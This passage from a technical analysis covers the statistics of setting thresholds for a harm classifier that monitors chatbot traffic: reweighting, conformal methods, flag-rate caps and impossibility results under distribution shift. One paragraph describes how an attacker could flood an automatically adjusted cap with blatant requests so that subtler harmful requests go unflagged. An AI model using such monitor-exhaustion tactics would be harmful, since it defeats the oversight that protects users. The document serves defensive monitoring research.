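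*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) bounds the resulting error by the sum of two terms. One reflects the remaining mismatch between the weighted source and the target, and the other grows as the weight becomes concentrated on fewer examples. Both are hard to keep small if the target contains inputs that the source lacks. A variant of the method therefore excludes target inputs with no close counterpart in the source, and its guarantee covers only the rest. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the approach more than halved the gap between actual and intended error rates compared with existing methods. An operator using this variant would still have to decide how to handle the excluded traffic, which may include the requests most likely to cause false alarms.

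Reweighting is harder for long prompts because almost every one is unique. An operator cannot count how often each occurs in the two samples and must rely on a model to generalise from similar prompts. A capable domain classifier may also learn differences unrelated to harm, such as formatting or the name of a new software version. If these details identify nearly every live prompt, the few source prompts that share them get very large weights. Reweighting also has little to work with if the source contains almost no slang or role-play, as is probably true of the Dolly instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

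Operators can make the task easier by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), which presents a method for choosing chatbot instructions, tested this approach with 40,000 ordinary chatbot queries as the source and about 39,000 prompts written to provoke harmful replies as the target. It trained a domain classifier on embeddings, used rejection sampling, and corrected for uncertainty in the weights to set an upper limit on the median toxicity score of the replies. The unweighted limit failed because, at 0.00078, it was slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. The weighted limit held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual median. A budget of 0.05% depends on the highest-scoring one in 2,000, where data are scarcer than around the median.

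An operator can also base the weights on a variable that explains the change. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if only the distribution of a simple variable has changed, and inputs with the same value of that variable keep their old distribution, then the correct weight is the ratio of the variable's new distribution to its old one. For example, if one product has grown from 5% to 20% of traffic, the operator can read both shares from its logs and give every exchange from that product a weight of 4, without modelling any text. This weight is wrong if the product's users have also changed.

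### What errors in the weights do

Suppose the operator in the biology example estimates that biology has grown to 15% of harmless traffic, when the true figure is 20%. It calculates a false-positive rate of 0.13% at the old threshold instead of 0.17%. If it raises the threshold until the calculated rate is 0.05%, and nearly all the remaining false flags are on biology questions, the true rate will be about 0.067%. That is a third above the budget, and a larger calibration set would not reduce the excess.

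Pournaderi shows that errors in the weights affect the result only if they are related to the score. For example, if the classifier flags cooking and sports questions equally often, misjudging how much one has grown relative to the other does no harm. The operator should therefore check its weights most carefully on the kinds of harmless requests that score highest.

If the operator can put a lower and an upper limit on each weight, Pournaderi gives a rule that is safe for any weights within those limits. It weights harmless examples above the threshold at their upper limits and those below it at their lower limits. With limits of 3 to 5 for biology questions and 0.8 to 0.9 for everyday requests, the estimated rate at the old threshold is 0.23% instead of 0.17%, so the operator has to raise the threshold further. The guarantee depends on the limits being correct, and for free text the limits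 themselves come from a model.

Almeida and colleagues assume that their estimated weights are accurate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured the effect of dropping that assumption in a related problem, where a system must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping wrong answers below a limit. Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 when given the exact weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them and allow for the error. It made no false certifications in either case. On a real shift from questions about one collection of passages to questions about news articles, it certified nothing.

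### How many examples the weighted data are worth

Weighting reduces the amount of information in a calibration set, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals n if all the weights are the same. Consider 10,000 harmless examples and a group that now makes up 20% of harmless traffic.

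| Group's share of the source | Examples from the group | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4 | about 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | about 250 |

At a budget of 0.05%, even unweighted data require 5,990 harmless examples, so an effective sample size of 6,800 looks just sufficient and 250 is far too small. In the second case, only ten examples represent a fifth of live traffic. Raising the effective sample size to 5,990 would take about 243,000 calibration examples, or far fewer if the operator collected more from the rare group.

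Even the 6,800 is too optimistic for a small budget. The formula measures how precisely the weighted data estimate an average to which all the examples contribute about equally, but a false-positive rate depends only on the flagged examples, which may have much larger weights than the rest. Pournaderi shows that n weighted examples are worth roughly n divided by the average weight in the part of live traffic where the errors occur. If nearly all false flags are on biology questions with a weight of 4, then 10,000 examples are worth only about 2,500 unweighted ones, and the operator needs about 24,000 to match 5,990 unweighted ones.

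In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target, so its examples get a weight of about 21. With a 5% limit on errors, the group is too small to account for all of them. In the worst case, the average weight where errors occur is 5.2, so 10,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 1,900 unweighted examples from the target, four times as many as rejection sampling would keep. With a 0.05% limit, all the errors could fall within the group. The average weight could then reach 21, and keeping all the examples would lose much of its advantage over rejection sampling.

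### Weighted conformal prediction and capped weights

Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift. Applied to a harm classifier, their method gives a new item with score s the p-value

p = (w(x) + weight of harmless calibration examples scoring at or above s) / (w(x) + weight of all harmless calibration examples)

and the operator flags the item if p ≤ α. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal p-value, and with correct weights it gives the same guarantee on average.

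"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test of weighting on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the mix of test cases was shifted, unweighted intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift, and matched that of an unweighted method given only the effective number of examples. Estimating the weights was far easier than it would be for text, because the data had only five numerical features and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights had exactly the right form for the shift.

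The p-value includes the new item's own weight, so it cannot get very small for items from groups that have grown a lot. If 10,000 calibration examples have a total weight of 10,000 and each item in a group has a weight of 200, p can never fall below 200/10,200, or about 2%, for that group. At a budget of 0.05%, the classifier would never flag anything from the group, however high it scored. The average guarantee would still hold, but this group, a fifth of traffic, would go unmonitored until the calibration examples had a total weight of about 400,000.

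Extreme weights can be capped. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) include the cap when estimating the weights, which stops the estimates from fitting a few unusual inputs too closely. Capping makes some live traffic count for too little, so they estimate how much traffic is affected and tighten the error limit by that amount.

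Capping the weights and subtracting the uncounted traffic from the budget works for the limits common in research, but a budget of 0.05% leaves almost no room for it. Lowering the biology weight from 4 to 3 would leave 5% of live traffic uncounted. In the worst case the classifier flags all of that traffic, so the operator would have to subtract 5 percentage points from a budget of 0.05%. Capping is feasible only if it leaves less than one exchange in 2,000 uncounted.

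### Relying less on the weights

Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a second model, so the estimate can still be accurate if one of them is wrong. For a harm classifier, the second model could estimate the probability that a flagged exchange is harmless. Suppose that, after biology traffic has grown, the model estimates that 1,500 of the day's flags are false. The operator then checks the model against the labels on flagged source examples, weighted to match live traffic. If the model undercounts false flags by the equivalent of 198 a day, the corrected estimate is 1,698.

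The correction averages zero if the second model is right, even when the weights are wrong, and it removes the model's error if the weights are right. When both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, so a 10% error in each might leave an error of about 1%.

In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) use this idea to keep the average error rate near its limit. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) aim for the stronger guarantee that holds with probability close to 1 − δ for a single calibration set. Both guarantees apply only as samples become large, because no useful guarantee is possible at a fixed sample size when the shift is completely unknown. At a budget of 0.05%, a calibration set of 100,000 may contain only a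 dozen harmless examples above the threshold, too few for large-sample approximations to be reliable.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating w(x) altogether. Their method learns a threshold h(x) that can differ from input to input, and encourages some multiple of it, βh(x), to resemble the unknown weight. This is possible because the source average of w(x)h(x) equals the target average of h(x). The average squared difference between βh(x) and w(x) over the source is therefore

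source average of (βh(x))² − 2 × target average of βh(x) + a constant

The operator can compute both averages from unlabelled data, and the constant does not affect which h is best. The method adds this penalty to a standard formula for fitting thresholds. If the samples are large and the available thresholds are flexible enough to represent w(x), the best fit keeps the target error rate at or below the intended level. The method may then apply different thresholds to two requests with the same score, which an operator might find hard to explain to users.

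Joshi and colleagues tested it on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, treating each experiment in turn as the target. The predicted label sets were meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. Actual coverage differed from 90% by an average of 1.56 percentage points, compared with 2.62 for a doubly robust method, 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.36 for ordinary conformal prediction. That error is modest relative to the 10% of misses the target allows, but it is about 31 times a budget of 0.05%.

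## Capping the share of unlabelled traffic that is flagged

Reweighting depends on weights that an operator cannot easily check. The operator can instead cap the share of traffic that is flagged, which it can measure without labels. This cap also limits false flags under any kind of shift, but it can make the classifier miss a large share of the harmful content.

### Why the flag rate bounds the false-positive rate

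In the identity flag rate = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × detection rate, the last term is never negative. Leaving it out and dividing by 1 − π gives

false-positive rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

Scott uses this inequality as a step in a proof. It is arithmetic, so it does not assume covariate shift or any resemblance between source and target. At the example's budget threshold, the flag rate is 0.13%, so the inequality guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.13%. The actual rate is 0.05%, but without labels the operator cannot rule out that all 1,300 flags were false.

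To be sure of meeting the budget, the operator raises the threshold until

flag rate ≤ α × (1 − π_max)

where π_max is an upper limit on prevalence. If π_max is 0.1%, this cap allows 499 flags in a million exchanges. It allows 495 if π_max is 1%, and 450 if it is 10%. An operator that overestimates prevalence a hundredfold therefore gives up only a tenth of its flags.

The cap has to come from evidence other than the classifier's own flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and missed most of the defects. If a judge that catches about a fifth of defects reports them in 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the judge raises false alarms. In one test the judge reported no defects at all, so no correction could recover the true share. A small random audit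 is enough to set the cap. If reviewers read 300 random live exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could conclude with 95% confidence that prevalence is below 1%.

### Setting the threshold on unlabelled scores

For a day that is already over, the bound requires only counting. If 499 of yesterday's million exchanges scored above a threshold, at most 499 harmless ones did. Chance matters when the operator uses a sample to choose a threshold for other traffic.

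Suppose that x of n randomly drawn live exchanges score above a threshold fixed in advance. The upper confidence limit u on the flag rate is the rate at which a sample would have only a chance δ of containing x flags or fewer:

Σ (i from 0 to x) C(n, i) u^i (1 − u)^(n − i) = δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-positive rate is then at most u/(1 − π_max). For 460 flags in a million exchanges and δ = 5%, u is 0.0497%, and the threshold passes.

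To choose the threshold from the same scores, an operator can use the order-statistic rule of Tong, Feng and Li, replacing harmless calibration examples with live exchanges and α with α(1 − π_max). With a million live scores, up to 462 may lie above the threshold. With seven million, a week's traffic, the limit is about 3,400 (0.0486% of the sample). The margin for chance only slightly reduces the share that can be flagged, because unlabelled scores are plentiful.

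The smallest usable sample is 5,996 exchanges, which arrive in about nine minutes. But nine minutes of traffic may not resemble the rest of the day, and many of the exchanges would come from the same few conversations. Drawing the sample at random from a whole week largely avoids both problems.

A threshold set this way adapts to new traffic without any model of what changed. For example, when biology questions become more common, more exchanges score above the old threshold, so the threshold rises with the next sample.

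### The most harm for a fixed number of flags

Scott treats a cap on flags as a goal in its own right. The controlled-discovery-rate criterion asks for the classifier that catches the most harm while flagging at most a fixed share of the target traffic. The Neyman-Pearson criterion limits the flagged share of harmless traffic instead. Scott places both in one family, with the constraint

θ × detection rate + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate ≤ limit

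Setting θ to 0 gives the Neyman-Pearson budget, and setting it to π gives a cap on the flag rate.

The Neyman-Pearson constraint limits only false flags, whereas the cap limits all flags, including correct ones. The cap is the natural constraint if each flag goes to a human reviewer or a second classifier, because the work depends on the total number of flags. Scott gives the example of a search engine whose users look only at the top results. An operator that mainly wants to avoid refusing harmless users has no reason to limit correct flags, and accepts the cap only because it can check the cap on unlabelled traffic.

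The best rule under the cap flags the exchanges most likely to be harmful, since each flag uses the same amount of the cap and flagging x catches η(x) harmful exchanges on average. Covariate shift with posterior drift preserves the order of inputs by η, so sorting live exchanges by η_source or by η_target puts the same ones in the top 0.05%. The operator finds the cutoff for the top 0.05% by counting unlabelled scores, without knowing the prevalence, the importance weights or how far the labels have drifted.

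The same ranking is best for the Neyman-Pearson budget, but the operator cannot find the right threshold in the same way, because it would have to know how many of the top-ranked exchanges are harmless. That number depends on the values of η_target as well as their order. With labels from the strict contractor, for example, the operator can get the order right but undercount the harmless exchanges near the top. Kalan and colleagues use labelled target examples of both classes to keep the Neyman-Pearson budget when both classes shift.

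Scott's result requires every kind of input in the target to also occur in the source (a support condition), because otherwise the source gives no ranking for it. The input may be very rare in the source, since the cap is calculated without importance weights. The classifier may still rank rare inputs poorly, because it had few examples to learn from.

The first theorem also assumes that the estimate of η_source is accurate for every input at once. The second covers kernel logistic regression, a standard method, and requires the importance weights to be bounded, although nobody has to estimate them. Scott sets the threshold at a plain quantile of the live scores and proves that the flagged set approaches the best one as the samples grow. The error bound in the first theorem includes the term √(log n / n), which is 0.37% for a million live exchanges, over seven times the budget in the example.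 An operator that wants a guarantee at a given sample size still needs the binomial calculation.

If any of these conditions fails, the classifier may catch less harm than it could, but the bound on false positives still holds. A request written in slang that never occurred in the source might get a score that is far too high or too low, but the cap would still limit the number of flags. Even a classifier that flagged 499 exchanges a day at random would stay within the budget, though it would catch only one harmful exchange every two days.

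### The cost in missed harm

The example's traffic contains 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, and the cap allows 499 flags. A perfect classifier, which ranks every harmful exchange above every harmless one, would therefore catch only about half of the harmful exchanges. Under the Neyman-Pearson budget, it would catch all of them with no false flags. The table shows how the best possible result depends on prevalence, assuming the operator knows it.

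| Prevalence | Harmful exchanges a day | Flags allowed | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 495 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 499 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 499 | 100% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 499 | 100% |

The example's imaginary classifier is imperfect, and its high threshold already produces 700 flags a day, so the cap requires an even higher threshold. If the classifier has diminishing returns throughout, it would then catch between about 430 and 499 harmful exchanges a day, at least 300 fewer than the 800 it catches at the budget threshold. At most 71 of its daily flags would be false, a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, which would use no more than a seventh of the operator's false-positive budget.

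At a prevalence of 0.001%, the same classifier would produce 508 flags at the budget threshold, 500 of them false. To meet the cap, the operator has to remove about eight flags. This lowers the detection rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, or one extra missed exchange every 25 days.

Whether the cap is reasonable depends on how prevalence compares with the budget. With the 1% budget common in research and a prevalence of 0.1%, the cap allows 9,990 flags a day, about ten times the number of harmful exchanges. The cap is therefore reasonable for very rare harms or loose budgets, but it makes the classifier miss many harmful exchanges when they outnumber the false flags that the operator would accept.

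### Subtracting flags known to be harmful

The cap is so strict because it treats every flag as potentially false. If the operator can prove that flagged harmful exchanges make up at least a share h of all traffic, it can subtract them:

false-positive rate ≤ (flag rate − h) / (1 − π)

The cap then rises to α(1 − π_max) + h. Proving that 600 flags a day are harmful would raise it from 499 to 1,099 flags. Proving all 800 would raise it to 1,299, and the operator could return to the budget threshold. Evidence about the highest-scoring items still counts at lower thresholds, because lowering the threshold does not remove any flags.

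Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, study a closely related problem, in which some calibration examples marked harmless are actually harmful. Unlabelled live traffic also mixes harmless and harmful items. In one of their examples, the scores follow the two bell curves described earlier, centred on 0 and 2, and 15% of the supposedly harmless examples are harmful. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of this mixture, but only 0.6% of truly harmless items and 30% of harmful ones. The correct threshold of 1.65 would catch 64% of harmful items. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, find a similar loss of detection in conformal methods.

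The correction of Yao and colleagues subtracts the part of the error rate that comes from hidden harmful items. For unlabelled traffic and a pure set of harmful examples, it amounts to subtracting

π / (1 − π) × (detection rate − flag rate)

from the flag rate. Yao and colleagues insert a lower limit on the contamination, here the prevalence π, and prove that the corrected threshold keeps the budget with a probability close to 1 − δ in large samples. An unbiased estimate is not good enough. In a simulation whose estimates scattered evenly around the true values, the method no longer kept the budget with high probability. When an estimate of π is too high by chance, the operator subtracts harmful flags that do not exist and sets the threshold too low. Yao and colleagues assume that experts in the field supply the lower limits, and leave open how to derive them from data.

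Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) instead need an upper limit on the share of anomalies in unlabelled data. They use it to guarantee a detection rate, and then try to keep false alarms low. An operator therefore has to decide which error to control before it can tell whether a cautious estimate of prevalence should be high or low.

### Estimating how much of the traffic is harmful

Combining lower limits on prevalence and the detection rate is one way to prove a lower limit on the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged. An operator usually has some labelled harmful examples, from past attacks or its own testers, and plenty of unlabelled traffic. Learning a classifier from this data is called positive-unlabelled learning, and estimating the harmful share of the traffic is called mixture-proportion estimation.

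These data alone cannot settle the harmful share. Suppose that 1,000 live exchanges look exactly like the known harmful examples. They may all be harmful, or 400 may be harmful and 600 may be harmless exchanges with the same wording. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) sets out the algebra. In the notation used here, for any ε between 0 and π,

π f₁ + (1 − π) f₀ = (π − ε) f₁ + (1 − π + ε) f₀′

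where f₀′ is a new harmless distribution that includes the share ε taken from the harmful one. Both sides describe the same traffic, so even an unlimited amount of it would not show which is right.

The ambiguity also limits what a learner can guarantee. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) proves that without knowing the prevalence π or making further assumptions, a learner can only guarantee a total error rate within a factor of (1 − π)/π of the best available classifier's. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that factor is 999.

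The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) introduced. Here, it means that harmless traffic is not itself a mixture containing the harmful distribution. Roughly, there must be some kind of harmful request that harmless users practically never send. Requests for working instructions for making a nerve agent might qualify. Irreducibility is much less plausible for penetration testing, where authorised professionals and criminals may send the same requests in similar proportions. Mansouri and Ben-David list two stricter assumptions from earlier work. One is that harmful and harmless inputs never overlap, and the other is that some identifiable set of inputs is purely harmful.

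Blanchard and colleagues also derive a lower limit on prevalence that needs no such assumption, but does need a clean sample of harmless live exchanges:

π ≥ (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

At the example's budget threshold this gives 0.08%, before any allowance for chance. But the formula contains the false-positive rate on live traffic, which is the unknown the operator wanted to control. Using the source rate instead can be dangerous. After biology questions grow to 20% of harmless traffic, the flag rate is 0.25%, and a source rate of 0.05% would put prevalence at 0.2% or more, twice the true figure. The operator would count about 1,200 new false flags as harmful.

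Labelled harmful examples do not solve the problem without assumptions either. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a harmless sample and unlabelled traffic give no useful upper limit on the harmful share that is valid for all distributions. With the two classes swapped, their theorem implies that harmful examples and unlabelled traffic give no such lower limit on that share.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, offer a practical estimate. They train a classifier to distinguish the known harmful examples from unlabelled traffic, and for each threshold they divide the share of traffic above it by the share of known harmful examples above it. If the harmful examples are representative, this ratio equals

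π + (1 − π) × false-positive rate / detection rate

The method picks the threshold where the ratio, plus an allowance for chance, is smallest. If harmful items but no harmless ones score above some threshold, the ratio at that threshold equals the prevalence. Garg and colleagues call this condition a pure positive bin.

If harmless exchanges also reach the highest scores, the prevalence estimate is too high. At the example's high threshold, 0.07% of traffic and 60% of harmful exchanges are flagged, and dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of 0.117% instead of 0.1%. An operator using this estimate would subtract about 930 harmful flags at the budget threshold, when there are 800. It could then lower the threshold until it flagged about 630 harmless exchanges a day, a rate of 0.063%. The ratio is useful as an upper limit on prevalence, which the basic cap also requires,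 but it is unsafe as a lower limit.

Sampling error adds to the difficulty. Garg and colleagues give an error bound that covers all thresholds at once. With a million live exchanges, 10,000 labelled harmful ones and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.25 percentage points at the high threshold. That is two and a half times the prevalence, so the resulting lower limit would be zero. A bound for one threshold fixed in advance would be tighter, but it would not remove the error from harmless exchanges with high scores.

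Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) later relaxed irreducibility to a more general condition in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* and showed how to adapt existing estimators to it. According to Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, this condition requires knowing the highest probability of harm that any input reaches, which is rarely available. In the example, if the operator knew that 86% of exchanges above the high threshold were harmful, it could multiply 0.117% by 0.86 to recover the true prevalence of 0.1%. Someone would have to read flagged exchanges to learn that figure.

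Hirose and colleagues replace irreducibility with the assumption that two features of each item, such as the score of a text and the age of the account that sent it, are independent within each class. Any relation between the features in the traffic then comes from mixing the classes, and two unlabelled samples with different prevalences are enough to estimate the class proportions. Irreducibility is hard to check, but a statistical test can check this assumption using only unlabelled data. The estimates become less precise as the two prevalences get closer, which is a serious drawback when both are a fraction of a percent.

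All these estimates also depend on the labelled harmful examples. If those examples come from old attacks and new attackers write differently, the measured detection rate may be far too high. Mansouri and Ben-David analyse the case where the labelled examples have a different mix of inputs but follow the same labelling rule. The number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the number of input features, and text classifiers use many features.

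### Stale samples, surges of attacks and groups of users

A threshold set on last week's scores keeps this week's flag rate under the cap only if the traffic is similar in both weeks. Suppose the operator draws its sample during the university holidays and biology questions then grow to 20% of harmless traffic, as in the earlier example. At a prevalence of 0.001%, the false-positive rate would rise from close to 0.05%, where the cap leaves it, to about 0.17% until the next update. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the unused part of the budget would absorb some or all of the increase.

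Updating the threshold frequently makes the classifier vulnerable to surges of harmful requests. When familiar attacks raised prevalence to 1% in the earlier example, the fixed threshold still caught 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges a day. A threshold that is automatically adjusted to meet the cap would rise until no more than 495 exchanges scored above it, so at least 9,505 harmful ones would get through. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending several hundred blatant requests a day to use up the flags, so that subtler requests go unflagged. The operator could forbid automatic increases in the threshold, but would then exceed the budget whenever the extra flags came from harmless biology questions, which the operator cannot distinguish from attacks by their scores.

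The cap also does not control which users receive the false flags. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers, which refused little user traffic overall, flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false flags at the same level of robustness. If expert chemists sent 1,000 of the million daily exchanges, a classifier could flag almost half their requests and still stay under the cap.

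An operator can apply a separate cap to any group it can identify in its logs, since the inequality holds within each group. About 6,000 unlabelled exchanges from the group are enough to start, and nobody has to read them. A cap causes the classifier to miss more harm in groups where harmful requests are more common. For example, if biology makes up 5% of traffic and 1% of biology requests are harmful, there are 500 harmful biology requests a day, but a separate cap at the 0.05% budget would allow the classifier to flag only 24 biology requests a day.

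## What no method can guarantee without target labels

Suppose a new kind of request, absent from the calibration data, makes up 2% of the example's live traffic, or 20,000 exchanges a day. The classifier flags 3% of them, which adds 600 flags a day, or 0.06% of all traffic. Of the other 980,000 exchanges, which are like the old traffic, 0.1% are harmful, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 0.05% of the rest.

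| | If the new requests are all harmful | If they are all harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,874 | 1,874 |
| False flags a day | 490 | 1,090 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Detection rate | 6.6% | 80% |

If the new requests are harmful, all 600 extra flags are correct. If they are harmless, those 600 flags alone exceed the 0.05% budget. The prompts, scores and source labels are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these data chooses the same threshold in both, or each threshold with the same probability if the method is randomized. A method that always stays within the budget in the harmless case must therefore be just as strict in the harmful case, where it misses attacks it could have flagged without exceeding the budget. Collecting more unlabelled traffic does not help, because that traffic would also be the same in both cases.

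An operator cannot use the covariate shift assumption to determine whether a new kind of request is harmful. Under this assumption, an input has the same probability of being harmful in the target as in the source, but that probability is undefined for requests that never occurred in the source. The problem is nearly the same if the new kind did occur in the source, but only once in a million exchanges. A calibration set of 100,000 exchanges would then contain no example of it about 90% of the time, so the operator would usually see the same data whether such requests were harmful or harmless.

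### Prediction sets that must include every label

Yang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one. They consider covariate shift with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, where the importance weights and the probability of each label given the input are both unknown. Suppose that, at some fixed sample size, a method's sets miss the true target label with probability at most α, whatever the distributions are. Then the set contains almost any given label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. If the label can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

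Qiu and colleagues prove a related result for guarantees with a failure probability δ. A method with such a guarantee leaves out any given label with probability at most α + δ. They add that a similar result holds when there are finitely many labels.

Both proofs rely on the difficulty of testing conditional independence. Covariate shift means that an exchange's label is independent of its origin, source or target, given the input. Yang and colleagues turn a prediction set into a test of this hypothesis by taking one more labeled exchange. If it came from the target, the test rejects the hypothesis when the label falls outside the set. If it came from the source, the test rejects at random with probability α. Whenever covariate shift holds, the test rejects with probability at most α, so it is valid.

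Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that for continuous inputs, every valid test of this hypothesis is useless because it rejects with probability at most α even when the hypothesis is false. The prediction sets must therefore miss at most a share α of target labels even when covariate shift fails. Yang and colleagues can then give the target exchanges any labels they like. The method never uses those labels, so its sets stay the same and must meet the same bound for the new labels.

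The test is useless because no continuous input occurs twice. If a source exchange and a target exchange have different labels, a tiny difference between their inputs could always be the reason. This problem does not arise with only two possible inputs, because one can compare source and target labels for each input separately. Shah and Peters also show that some violations are far from every distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, and that no valid test can detect even those.

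### What carries over to a threshold

A threshold defines a prediction set for each exchange. If the classifier flags the exchange, the set contains only the label "harmful"; otherwise it contains both labels. The set misses the true label exactly when the classifier flags a harmless exchange. If the set must contain "harmless" for at least a share 1 − α of live traffic, the classifier may flag at most a share α of that traffic, averaged over calibration sets.

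With two labels, the impossibility theorem leads back to the cap on the flag rate. The cap holds whatever labels the live traffic has, because it counts every flag as a possible mistake.

For a guarantee with failure probability δ, the bound α + δ is too loose to be informative, since it is 5.05% when δ is 5%. If labels may change freely, the two-worlds argument gives a tighter bound. If every live exchange were harmless, the false-positive rate would equal the flag rate, so a method that kept the false-positive rate within α with probability 1 − δ would also keep the flag rate within α with that probability. The method receives the same data in the real world, so its flag rate stays within α there with the same probability. In the example, this limits the method to 500 flags per million exchanges, and the cap already allows 499. Without an assumption or evidence about the labels, a better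 method could gain at most one flag a day.

The infinite-length result does not carry over, because it requires infinitely many possible labels. For a finite number, *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) gives a worst-case average set size of at least 1 − α times the number of labels. With two labels and a budget of 0.05%, that is 1.999. A classifier can still be useful at that size, because one that flags 0.05% of traffic satisfies the bound and may catch nearly all the harm if only 0.001% of traffic is harmful.

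Yang and colleagues average errors over all target traffic, whereas a false-positive rate averages over harmless traffic only. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a harsher impossibility result for error limits within each class, which is closer to the operator's problem. If nothing is known about prevalence, the flagged exchanges might be the only harmless ones, and the false-positive rate would be 100%. The cap avoids this by using π_max, the upper limit on prevalence. The paper names covariate shift and label shift as assumptions that would make useful guarantees possible.

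### When the number of possible inputs is finite

Text is not continuous, so the theorem of Shah and Peters does not strictly apply to prompts. However, the number of possible prompts is enormous, and Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that a very large finite set still makes domain adaptation hard. They study how many examples a learner needs to train an accurate classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

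Their assumptions are generous to the learner. Covariate shift holds, every input has one fixed label, and no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. The learner even knows a very simple family of rules, one of which makes no mistakes on the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the bound. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below 1/2, the learner needs a combined total of at least

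√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs)

source and target examples. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ prompts of 20 words. With ε and δ both at 10%, the bound is about 8 × 10²⁹ examples. The square root also appears in the birthday problem, where it marks roughly how many draws it takes before the same item turns up twice.

Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which a sample not much larger than the bound is enough. Most of that sample can be unlabelled, and the labelled part can be an ordinary size. In principle, unlabelled traffic can therefore replace labels, but this would take more traffic than any operator will ever have.

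The bound covers the worst case, but real labels have more structure. If similar inputs usually share a label, a learner can copy the label of the nearest source example. Ben-David gives an error guarantee for this method. The term that depends on sample size shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d + 1)), for m source examples and d features. With ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples, and text embeddings have hundreds of features. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar harm when one added word can change the subject from a food to a chemical weapon, as with "mustard" and "mustard gas".

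Scott replies that optimal adaptation is still possible under covariate shift, even if source and target are very different. His theorem is compatible with the hardness result because it concerns a cap on flags instead of the total error rate, and because it guarantees only that the classifier approaches the best possible one as the samples grow. Even the best possible classifier may be poor, and an operator with a fixed amount of data can be certain only of the cap.

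The doubly robust methods rely on Scott's assumption that every kind of target input occurs in the source, and their guarantees also hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. If some kinds of request occur only in the target, the operator cannot tell whether they are harmful, even with infinite samples.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results give too much weight to rare, difficult cases. They assume that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn from a known distribution, and they judge a learner by its average error. A lower bound on that error then depends on how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. If the operator believes there is a 90% chance that the new requests are harmful, more unlabelled traffic does not change that figure. The average performance may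 look acceptable, but it depends on a belief that the operator cannot check against the traffic, and in one case in ten the operator would far exceed the error budget.

### What stays unknown

In the example, the new requests may also be a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.049% to 0.111%, and the detection rate anywhere from about 4% to 88%. The detection rate is much less certain because any of the 19,400 new requests that the classifier did not flag could be harmful, while at most 600 new requests can be false positives. An operator can therefore put a useful worst-case limit on false positives, but hardly any on misses.

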